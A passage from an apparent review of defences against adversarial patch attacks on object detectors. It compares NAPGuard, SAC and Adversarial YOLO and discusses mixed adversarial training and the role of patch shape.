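|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
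| Adversarial YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

NAPGuard is a detector that draws boxes around patches. All three defences improved against attacks missing from their training, and SAC improved greatly, although Adversarial YOLO gained only 4 points against AdvCloak. More varied training patches can therefore help with unfamiliar designs. But nearly all images in the new training set still had one patch per person, so the improvement does not show that the defences would also find scattered pieces.

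It is also unclear how much the shape of the training patches matters. Zheng and colleagues write that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes because it was trained only on rectangles. In their comparison, the detector's AP50 with NAPGuard was 78.5% for a square patch and between 74.1% and 77.4% for patches shaped like a circle, a dog and a cartoon figure. The lowest score, 52.2%, was for a rectangular patch. The patches came from different attacks, so shape may explain little of the difference in scores.

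Mixed training also worked in Winter and colleagues' experiments, but they tested only attacks that make small changes across the whole image. They excluded patches because people can see them, and because measures such as patch size and shape are hard to compare with the strength of faint noise. They excluded physical attacks because lighting, printing and camera angles are hard to standardise.

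Researchers fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on images attacked in different ways. Some attacks make a detector misclassify objects, one creates false detections, and another disrupts both the boxes and the classes. In the mixed training sets, each original photograph appeared with only one attack. Training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims made the detectors more robust than training on any single attack.

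Winter and colleagues tested on the same group of attacks they used to build the training sets, so a mixture had the advantage of including more of the attacks the detector would face. The result is still useful to a defender who can list the likely attacks in advance. By analogy, training on solid, scattered and background patches might protect better than training on solid patches alone. But the attacks in their test differ in the errors they are meant to cause, not in where the changed pixels lie, so the analogy is only a reason to try such a mixture.
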